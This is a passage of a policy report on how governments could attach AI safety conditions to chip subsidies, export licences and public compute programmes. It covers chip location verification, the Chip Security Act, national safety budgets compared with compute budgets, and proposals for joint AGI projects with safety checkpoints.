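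A large shareholder could in principle press a company's directors to take safety risks seriously, but the government gave up most of that influence at Intel by agreeing to vote with the board. Its stake also gives it a reason to be lenient with the company. At July's price, a safety rule that lowered Intel's share price by 5 per cent would reduce the value of the government's stake by about $2.2 billion, whereas a plain grant would have exposed it to no such loss. Any agency that enforced safety conditions on companies like Intel would therefore need to be separate from the one that holds the shares.

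## Building safety checks into subsidised chips

Intel negotiated away most of its subsidy conditions in a single agreement. A check built into the chips might last longer than such conditions, because it would stay with the chips and would not depend on reports from the subsidised company. The simplest check would confirm roughly where a chip is, and a more ambitious one would prove what someone had used it for. A government could fund research on either, or require it in return for a subsidy or an export licence.

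Most advocates want these checks to enforce American export controls, which restrict sales of the best AI chips to China and some other countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a researcher at the Institute for Progress who says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report.

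The link to AI safety is less direct. Governments that agreed to limit very large training runs would need to know where the necessary chips were. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study for the think tank IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that export controls would be a good way to test methods that could later be used to monitor such an agreement.

### What the research money could cover

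The National Semiconductor Technology Center is legally required to research measurement for security and supply-chain checks, a duty that would easily cover ways to locate a chip and make its own records trustworthy. GAO reports that the Commerce Department's current call for proposals accepts projects in this area, so a company or university could already apply.

The department is not required to fund one, and GAO describes none of the research awards announced since September 2025 as work on checking AI chips. The centre that would have been the obvious place for such work has barely restarted since it was cancelled.

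A condition on the factory subsidies would have a different weakness. The subsidies go mainly to companies that make chips and materials, but a location check would be built into a chip's design and its firmware (the basic software that runs inside it), which Nvidia and AMD control. An export licence puts the duty on whoever ships the finished chip, and Congress has concentrated on exports.

### How a location check works

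Delay-based location verification, the method that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favoured in 2024, relies on the time signals take to travel. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, a long identifying number that never leaves the chip. Trusted "landmark" servers are at known locations near the main data centre hubs. A landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute an answer that no other chip could produce. The landmark checks the answer and records how long it took to arrive.

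Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. The table shows what could be inferred from delays measured by a landmark in Singapore.

| Time to reply | Farthest the chip could be | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore or very close to it |
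| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip is in the region and not in China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in southern China, or in Singapore on a slow connection |

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Investigators should treat a slow reply as a reason to look more closely. Comparing replies to several landmarks narrows the area. The research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

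In the study for IAPS, chip makers run the landmark servers and BIS asks for checks from time to time. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems wise, since a chip maker that reports a customer may lose that customer. CSET would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Checkers need that record to tell whether a chip's measured location is the right one.

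Regulators learn nothing from the location check while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip can respond only once it is installed and connected to a network. The check also doesn't identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a system for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's response would look the same in both cases. CSET expects location checks to produce leads, which inspectors would have to follow up in person.

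### Proving what a chip has been used for

Chips that record their own use could fill some of these gaps. One design, known as FlexHEG, adds a secure, tamper-resistant processor that can apply rules. The processor might sign a record of how many chips had worked together and for how long, which a regulator could compare with a limit on training runs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could rely on the chip to apply the rules wherever it was.

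Secure processors are much further off than location checks. The same survey rated location checks based on signal delay as highly feasible within two to four years, and about six months later Nvidia announced a tool that estimates a chip's location. IAPS found that a software-only version looked practical and fairly cheap. A secure processor has to be part of the chip's design, so a government that wanted one in the chips of the early 2030s would need to start the research soon.

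Public research money would do more good on chips that report on their users' work than on location checks. Companies can add a location check cheaply once a law requires it. Chip makers have little commercial reason to develop reporting chips, because few customers would pay extra for them and rivals could copy much of what the developer learned.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's was the last approval the three main bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,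 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance of becoming law.

| Measure | Main effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Commerce must require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Due to join the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Due to join the defence bill |
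| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | Due to join the defence bill |
| Remote-access rule | Licences for overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese firms | In force since 19 November |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Limits on AI chip exports to most countries | Repealed |

The final rule under the Chip Security Act might not involve the chip at all, because the House committee's text lets Commerce choose among several kinds of check, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, quotes the text at length in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, since "periodic" ones give smugglers time to prepare, and objects that the central record of where chips are and who uses them is optional.

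The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 draft. It would have two years from enactment to assess stronger features and another two to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law this month, the stronger features might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, enough time for one or two more process generations.

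Commerce has meanwhile acted on its own authority. It formally repealed the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, according to an investors' newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*), and announced the remote-access rule on 16 November (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, and companies already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). An Nvidia H200, which Washington still lets into China case by case, rates about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The rule covers the weak point of location checks because it applies to chips that are where they should be but are used by somebody in China.

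### What Nvidia has released

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates location from server data and signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. It also appointed a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

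Three days later Huang told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company has good reasons to police its customers now, but it could relax a requirement it adopted voluntarily more easily than one set by law.

### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this and put nothing in writing. But it now plans to make a tracking tool compulsory for some customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible.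 Tech Policy Press also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, but its stronger argument is that regulators could not interpret the results without foreign cooperation and extensive checking.

Much of the cost comes from that checking. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Sematech's annual budget was 16 times the cost of the most expensive version. CSET more cautiously calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Following up the leads would also require paying inspectors. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave the agency short.

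Privacy depends on which check a government chooses. A delay check needs only a chip's identity and the timing of its reply, so it reveals far less than an in-person inspection. Nvidia's tool also collects data from the servers, and customers have to trust Nvidia with it. Proof of use would be the most sensitive because it records a customer's work. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. The check would then control the use of chips rather than only monitor it, and foreign buyers could reasonably worry about depending on a licence from Washington.

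Chip makers fear that such worries will cost them exports. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts. They admitted that they would profit from the bill, so both sides have a financial interest. The three companies' argument is plausible for countries where officials now hesitate to approve sales, but weaker for buyers who can already get the chips easily, because the check would only burden them.

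Buyers might also turn to suppliers whose chips lack the feature. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but it would be developing its own chips anyway. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that American sales of H200 chips did not seem to be slowing that effort. Leaving out location checks would therefore do little to keep Chinese customers. The more serious limit is that the checks do not cover chips that other countries design and make themselves. An international agreement on AI would need those countries to fit similar features.

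### Why a consortium might find it easier

A chip maker that adds a safety check alone risks losing customers who dislike the check to its nearest competitor. If all the leading suppliers adopt the check together, those customers can only turn to companies with worse chips. Such an agreement is easier to reach because few firms design and make leading AI chips. Nvidia's announcement weakens the argument for acting together somewhat, since the company didn't wait for anyone else. But Nvidia's customers badly want its chips, and Congress was about to legislate. A smaller maker would have had less freedom to go first.

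A joint body could also run one shared set of landmark servers. The saving would be small, but regulators would get results in one format, and an independent operator could hide each company's customer list from the others, much as imec keeps its partners' research separate. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS makes any of them compulsory. A consortium could compare those methods on the same chips, as Sematech compared chipmaking machines.

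The members would still want the cheapest check that met their obligations. Sematech's members chose its research, and the association that called chip tracking potentially infeasible represents the companies that would sit on the new body's board. The government should therefore decide what a check must prove, such as which country a chip is in, and how often the chip must respond. It should leave the engineering to the consortium.

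## What today's national compute programmes fund and require

Governments also influence AI by buying finished chips and deciding who may use them. Their budgets and access rules show how much they have chosen to do for AI safety at this stage of the supply chain.

### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, Bruch (2026) reports. According to NSF, the centre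 will run the national portal and coordinate the organisations that provide resources.

That award comes to $7 million a year and pays more for administration and user support than for chips. The task force that designed NAIRR had recommended $2.6 billion over six years. The overview of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists $655 million for AI research of all kinds and $81 million for a large scientific computing facility, but no separate sum for NAIRR. Much of NAIRR's computing comes from company donations and machines that federal agencies already owned, so it has no compute budget to compare with a safety budget.

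When NSF opened the pilot, it gave priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and it later widened the pilot to other subjects. That initial priority is the closest any American compute programme has come to reserving computing time for AI safety.

The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The White House leads it, and the Department of Energy is building a platform to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order named no budget, as Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* pointed out. In July 2026 officials announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis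 Mission* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of the $5 billion is new. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, traces most of the mission's funding to the department's regular annual budget. Congress added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. FedScoop lists $320 million of investments announced in December 2025 and a call for proposals worth at least $293 million.

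The clearest figure for compute is a fiscal 2027 request for $1.2 billion to fund a new office that would manage the Energy Department's part in the mission. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that the office had no earlier funding. According to the White House budget, the money would support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. AMD is working with the department on one of the machines, Lux, and Oracle and Nvidia are working with it on two others, Equinox and Solstice (Department of Energy, 2026). Congress may not approve the request. When IFP wrote, the House had signalled that it would leave the money out, and the Senate was undecided.

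None of the 18 scientific challenges that the White House listed in July is about making AI itself safe. They range from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. One would use AI to improve chip materials and manufacturing, partly for AI computing, so the Genesis Mission could raise AI capabilities in the same way as the chip consortia. Another would use AI to detect biological threats. That might limit the damage if someone used an AI system to make a pathogen, but it would not make the system less likely to help.

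Federal money for testing AI goes mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The administration has asked to raise that to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives slightly different figures, a rise from $11 million to $28 million.

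Not all of this is AI safety as defined here. The House Science Committee's breakdown of the increase includes $11 million to evaluate AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". The administration also expects CAISI to speed up the adoption of American AI abroad, which is a commercial goal.

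The same budget would cut NSF's regular funding from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion. NSF expects it would then fund 7 per cent of proposals, down from 18 per cent. University researchers who study AI safety could have free computing time from NAIRR but no grant to pay the people who would use it.

### The British programme

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, the largest of them Isambard-AI in Bristol. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of that would expand AIRR twentyfold, and up to £750 million would pay for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh.

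The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the government, has a separate line in the ministry's accounts. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for the next four years, noting that this would "maintain current operations". Officials planned to multiply the computing power by 20 while the institute's budget fell in real terms.

Both plans grew in 2026. In June the ministry announced £750 million for a new AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips, in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The machine will join AIRR in 2030 and is separate from the £750 million Edinburgh supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. In October the Chancellor announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*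 (2026). If the institute spends this over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £100 million of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their systems. The AI Security Institute tests those systems, so the government will be evaluating the products of companies whose support it depends on. Ministers could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the management of the laboratory and the institute separate.

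By 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, signed access agreements with the major developers and hired over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. The government announced both the institute's forerunner and AIRR in 2023. The institute was testing unreleased models by 2024, before the supercomputer Isambard-AI came fully into service in July 2025.

AIRR is also unusual in guaranteeing computing time for safety work. DSIT promised the institute a dedicated track, which the institute can allocate as it likes, and the institute already uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced systems, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). The roadmap does not specify the size of the track.

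DSIT also guaranteed computing time to the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million body that backs British AI companies. Each company it supports can get up to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so 1 million GPU hours equals about 114 chips running for a year.

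### Europe, India, Canada and China

The European Union funds computing through EuroHPC, a joint body with its member states. Its AI factories combine supercomputers with data and advisers, and mostly serve researchers and smaller companies. The European Commission puts public funding for the factories and their supercomputers at about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to raise €20 billion to build them. The EU would pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, host countries would at least match the EU's share, and private investors would supply the rest.

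EU spending on AI safety is harder to find because it is scattered. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, offered about €9 million in contracts in 2025 for outside help testing powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. That sum excludes the office's staff costs and any relevant research grants.

India's budget is the easiest to read because it lists safety separately. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, including 45.6 billion for computing capacity and 205 million (about $2.5 million) for "Safe and Trusted AI". Under the safety heading, the mission has funded work such as detecting faked videos and reducing bias, which overlaps only partly with preventing serious harm.

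Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million over five years for a new safety institute. Of the computing money, up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to support commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing time.

China's spending is the hardest to total, since it passes through ministries, local governments, state companies and investment funds. The largest scheme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", places data centres in inland regions with cheap power. Officials said in 2024 that direct investment in its eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, about $6 billion, and had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan overall. Several cities also give companies vouchers for computing. The central government has published no safety budget to compare with these sums.

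### Safety money as a share of compute money

The table compares these budgets. The American figures are requests for a single year, and the others are multi-year plans.

| Programme | Compute money counted | AI safety money counted | Safety as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2027 request | $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers | $27 million for CAISI | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 plans | £1 billion for AIRR | £240 million for the AI Security Institute | 24% |
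| United Kingdom, with 2026 additions | £1 billion to £1.75 billion for AIRR | £360 million for the institute | 21–36% |
| European Union, 2021–27 | €10 billion for AI factories and supercomputers | €9 million in testing contracts | 0.1%, a minimum |
| India, 2024–29 | 45.6 billion rupees | 205 million rupees | 0.4% |
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$2 billion | C$50 million | 2.5% |
| China | No reliable total | No published figure | Unknown |

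The British range is wide because it is unclear whether the Edinburgh supercomputer announced in June comes out of the original £1 billion. Counting it separately would lower the share to about 14 per cent. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the ministry's £2 billion for its AI plan included the institute's £240 million, which is 12 per cent. Even at that lower figure, Britain's safety share is about five times that of the United States or Canada.

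The American share would fall to 1.8 per cent if the $5 million for evaluations about free speech were excluded. The share also depends on Congress. If the House prevails on the supercomputers and CAISI still gets its increase, that line would contain no new compute money for safety funding to lag behind. This could happen, because the House's draft gives NIST's laboratories almost everything the administration requested.

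A low percentage of funding for safety can exaggerate how much safety is neglected, partly because chips cost more than researchers. Compute money also pays for much work that has little to do with more powerful AI, such as weather models and cancer research. And some users of public computers study AI safety, which does not appear in a hardware budget.

If DSIT reserved a tenth of the computing time on the original £1 billion AIRR for the AI Security Institute, that time would be worth £100 million. The safety total would rise to £340 million, against £900 million for everyone else, which would increase the ratio between them from 24 to 38 per cent.

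The effect would be larger in India, where the mission offers more than 38,000 chips at an average price of about 65 rupees an hour. One per cent of them, or 380 chips, would provide 3.3 million hours in a year, worth about 216 million rupees. That is slightly more than the whole five-year budget for safe and trusted AI. A government that finds it hard to raise its safety budget could therefore support a good deal of safety work by setting aside a small share of the chips it already owns.

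But safety research also needs funding for staff. India's safety researchers would need salaries before they could use 380 chips, and skilled testers are probably scarcer than computing time in most of these countries. Reserved time works best in a country like Britain, which already has a staffed institute to use it.

### Public money against private money

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. Its data-centre sales were therefore nearly $1.2 billion a day. The American request for AI supercomputers in fiscal 2027 equals about one day of those sales, and the $5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission equals a little over four days.

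Private spending also far exceeds public spending in Britain. DSIT counted £44 billion of private investment in British AI data centres in the 12 months before its roadmap, against up to £2 billion of public money over about five years. It acknowledged that public machines would make up "only a small share" of the country's computing. It expected demand for frontier AI computing to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that is even roughly right, AIRR will be much further behind the leading developers in 2030 than it is now, even after a twentyfold expansion.

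The American, British, European, Indian and Canadian compute plans add up to about $5.5 billion a year, if the gigafactories go ahead and take five years to build. That is around 1.3 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, which are running at about $430 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent a day. At that rate, by a rough calculation, an extra 1.3 per cent would bring any given level of training compute forward by about three days.

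Even three days is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that developers of the most advanced systems would use all the public chips, when most go to universities, laboratories and small companies. The figure leaves out China, where the state has a bigger role and the totals are unknown. It also leaves out indirect effects, such as students who learn on public machines and go on to work for the leading developers, and Genesis research that might improve the chips themselves.

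The gigafactories could matter more than this average suggests. Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. A site with 100,000 chips could supply that many in under two weeks. The resulting model would still lag behind the leading systems of 2026, but a European company that could not have afforded such a run might become a serious developer. Like the VLSI Project, a gigafactory would help lagging firms catch up more than it would advance the frontier.

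Public money is a much larger part of independent safety work than of capability work. Britain's institute had £66 million in 2025/26, several times what the Frontier Model Forum has allocated to research and testing since it began. Developers' internal safety budgets are surely bigger than either, but developers do not publish them, and the work is not independent because their own staff do it. An extra $100 million of public money would therefore hardly affect capability but could transform outside testing. If it went to CAISI, it would more than quadruple the centre's annual budget.

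### What users have to accept

Most of the programmes' conditions concern who the users are and how they protect data. The order that set up the Genesis Mission calls for strict cybersecurity and data access controls for its private partners, according to Converge Digest. EuroHPC's rules favour users based in Europe and allow it to exclude suppliers on security grounds. Its AI factories give start-ups and smaller companies free computing time, with a simpler application for small amounts than for projects above 50,000 GPU hours. Canada's scheme for smaller companies pays up to two thirds of the bill for computing from a Canadian provider and half for computing from abroad.

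None of these programmes appears to make access depend on testing an AI system for dangerous abilities. Such a rule would be pointless for most users. A hospital that trains a model to read scans will not produce a cyberweapon, and a start-up with a million GPU hours has about a thirtieth of the computing that Meta used for one model in 2024. But a programme could apply the rule only above a threshold, such as 10 million GPU hours, which would exempt nearly all of today's users and still cover a large training run at a gigafactory.

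Britain could introduce a testing requirement most easily. DSIT allocates time on AIRR under its own policy, so ministers could add the requirement without a new law, though the next minister could remove it just as quickly. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* says that the department will control who may use the next machine, while the host must keep the service secure. DSIT's published principles for allocating time favour ambitious projects, national priorities and speed, and do not mention testing.

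The British government also has some influence as a customer. In its June plan, it promised to buy £150 million of new chips from start-ups and British designers, in some cases before the chips exist. A buyer that commits this early can ask for features that are hard to add later, such as a secure record of how much computing a customer has used. The companies might raise their prices, but they have few other customers at that stage, so they would have more reason than Nvidia to agree.

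The EU and China rely more on general laws than on the terms of their subsidies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, whether or not it used public compute. China requires many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before release, but the authorities are concerned with political content as well as accidents and misuse.

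A general law reaches far more developers than a condition on subsidised chips, which covers only the 1 per cent or so of computing that governments pay for. A strict condition might also drive developers towards private computers, which a general law avoids. The gap in the subsidy rules therefore matters less in Europe than in the United States, which has no federal law requiring developers to test their most powerful models.

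### The American order on federal land

The United States came closest to a safety condition for data centres on 14 January 2025, six days before President Biden left office. He signed an executive order that told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites where companies could build very large AI data centres. The companies would have to pay for construction, bring enough new clean power to run the sites, and buy a suitable share of chips made in America. The chip requirement tied the plan to the CHIPS Act factories.

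The order imposed two duties directly related to AI safety. A developer had to follow security standards for the site, its equipment and its models' "weights", the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The developer also had to agree with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to help evaluate the models it developed or ran there. The government was offering land and faster permits in return for testing, so the condition would have cost taxpayers very little.

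President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, 190 days after Biden signed it and before any developer had leased a site under it, so no company ever had to comply. The replacement order kept the federal land and quicker permits, and also offered loans, grants and tax incentives. A data-centre project could qualify by showing a commitment of at least $500 million or a demand for more than 100 megawatts of power. The new order did not require model evaluations. A day later the Energy Department named four sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

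The benefit survived without the condition attached to it. Like the terms that the Commerce Department dropped from CHIPS Act awards, the data-centre duties were not in a statute, and they were weaker than those terms because no contracts backed them. If one company had signed a lease with testing duties before July 2025, the government would have had to renegotiate the lease to remove them. Biden's officials could hardly have arranged such a lease in six days, but an earlier order might have produced a few.

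### Export consortia and voluntary audits

In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program, which asks companies to form consortia and sell complete AI packages abroad. Each package must cover everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. The government helps the chosen consortia with diplomacy, loans, guarantees and other finance.

Unlike Sematech's members, the members of these consortia mostly supply different parts, such as chip designs and cloud services, and cooperate on sales instead of research. They have little reason to share technical knowledge beyond what makes their products work together. Each package must obey export controls and include security measures that protect its models from theft or tampering. A model protected in this way can still help its user attack somebody.

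The consortia would suit a safety condition quite well, though. Foreign governments buying a whole package will want some assurance that it is safe, and a common test could save each of them from running its own. Washington could require every subsidised package to include an independent report on the model's dangerous abilities. American companies might object that Chinese sellers face no such rule, but a credible test could also help them win over cautious buyers.

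The administration turned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

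The companies will hire their auditors a month before anyone settles the standards for the audits. Sematech's auditor, by contrast, had a law and an operating plan to check against, and Sematech's grants depended on the audit. The accord's commitments do not seem to be tied to public money, so a company that broke one would lose some reputation and perhaps some goodwill in Washington.

The government could attach those commitments to agreements it already has. In December 2025 the Energy Department signed up 24 organisations to collaborate on the Genesis Mission, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The department could make the audits a condition of continued partnership without needing money from Congress.

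The threat of losing a Genesis partnership would put little pressure on companies of this size. For Nvidia, losing a $1.2 billion programme that it shares with AMD and others would matter very little. Land, power connections, export licences and government contracts are worth much more to the leading developers, and the January 2025 order used the first two. A government that wants to attach safety duties to public support will get more by attaching them to permissions that companies cannot get elsewhere than to its compute budget.

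## Whether a joint AI research body would favour safety

Governments that give AI developers chips, land or computing time still leave each developer to do its own research. Some researchers and politicians want developers, or even countries, to do that research together, as chip makers did in Sematech. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match skilled people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has set up such a body, so the debate about its effect on AI safety relies on the record of chip consortia, a simple mathematical model and a lot of judgement.

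### Who would pool what

In *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, published in The Fulcrum, Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called for a "SEMATECH for AI". Companies, universities and non-profits would pool pre-competitive research that the market neglects, such as alternatives to today's language models and tests of what AI systems can do. The body would be narrow, temporary and dependent on private capital, and would share its results widely. Frazier's main aim is to keep the United States ahead of rival countries, and testing is one of several research topics. An earlier paper by Frazier argued for a very different, international body that would study AI risks.

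European proposals for a joint AI research body take their name from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has proposed a European AI research council on similar lines. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues describe how such a body might work. Member countries would pool chips, money and researchers to build large general-purpose models, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Juijn and colleagues hope this would strengthen Europe's economy and security and solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy. The Commission's initiatives so far fall well short of a shared research centre, according to *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also favours a CERN for AI. In *My recent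 lecture at Berkeley*, he blames the lack of progress on the absence of a detailed plan that suits companies and governments.

An American national project would pool the most resources. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), doesn't endorse such a project but considers how the government might run one, with the leading developers' work under its direct control. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) used the same comparison for a project devoted to safety.

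Two proposals would bring in American allies. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a public–private partnership that would start with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would pay one or more companies to build AGI and would ban the largest training runs elsewhere on their territory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* favours this precedent partly because AGI, like satellite communications, would have mainly commercial uses.

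### How pooling could help safety

Besides sparing developers from building the same tests separately, a joint body could reduce the pressure to race. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a single project would have no domestic rivals.

A single project would also give the government one place to apply rules. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical staff to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. At formal checkpoints, the team would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for alerting the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and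 a half hours to under one.

The interval between tests matters a lot. Hastings-Woodhouse compares three companies' safety policies, which measured progress in effective computing, a figure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI's policy required tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective computing grew 64-fold, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. A joint project could adopt OpenAI's interval for everybody, but it could equally adopt Google DeepMind's.

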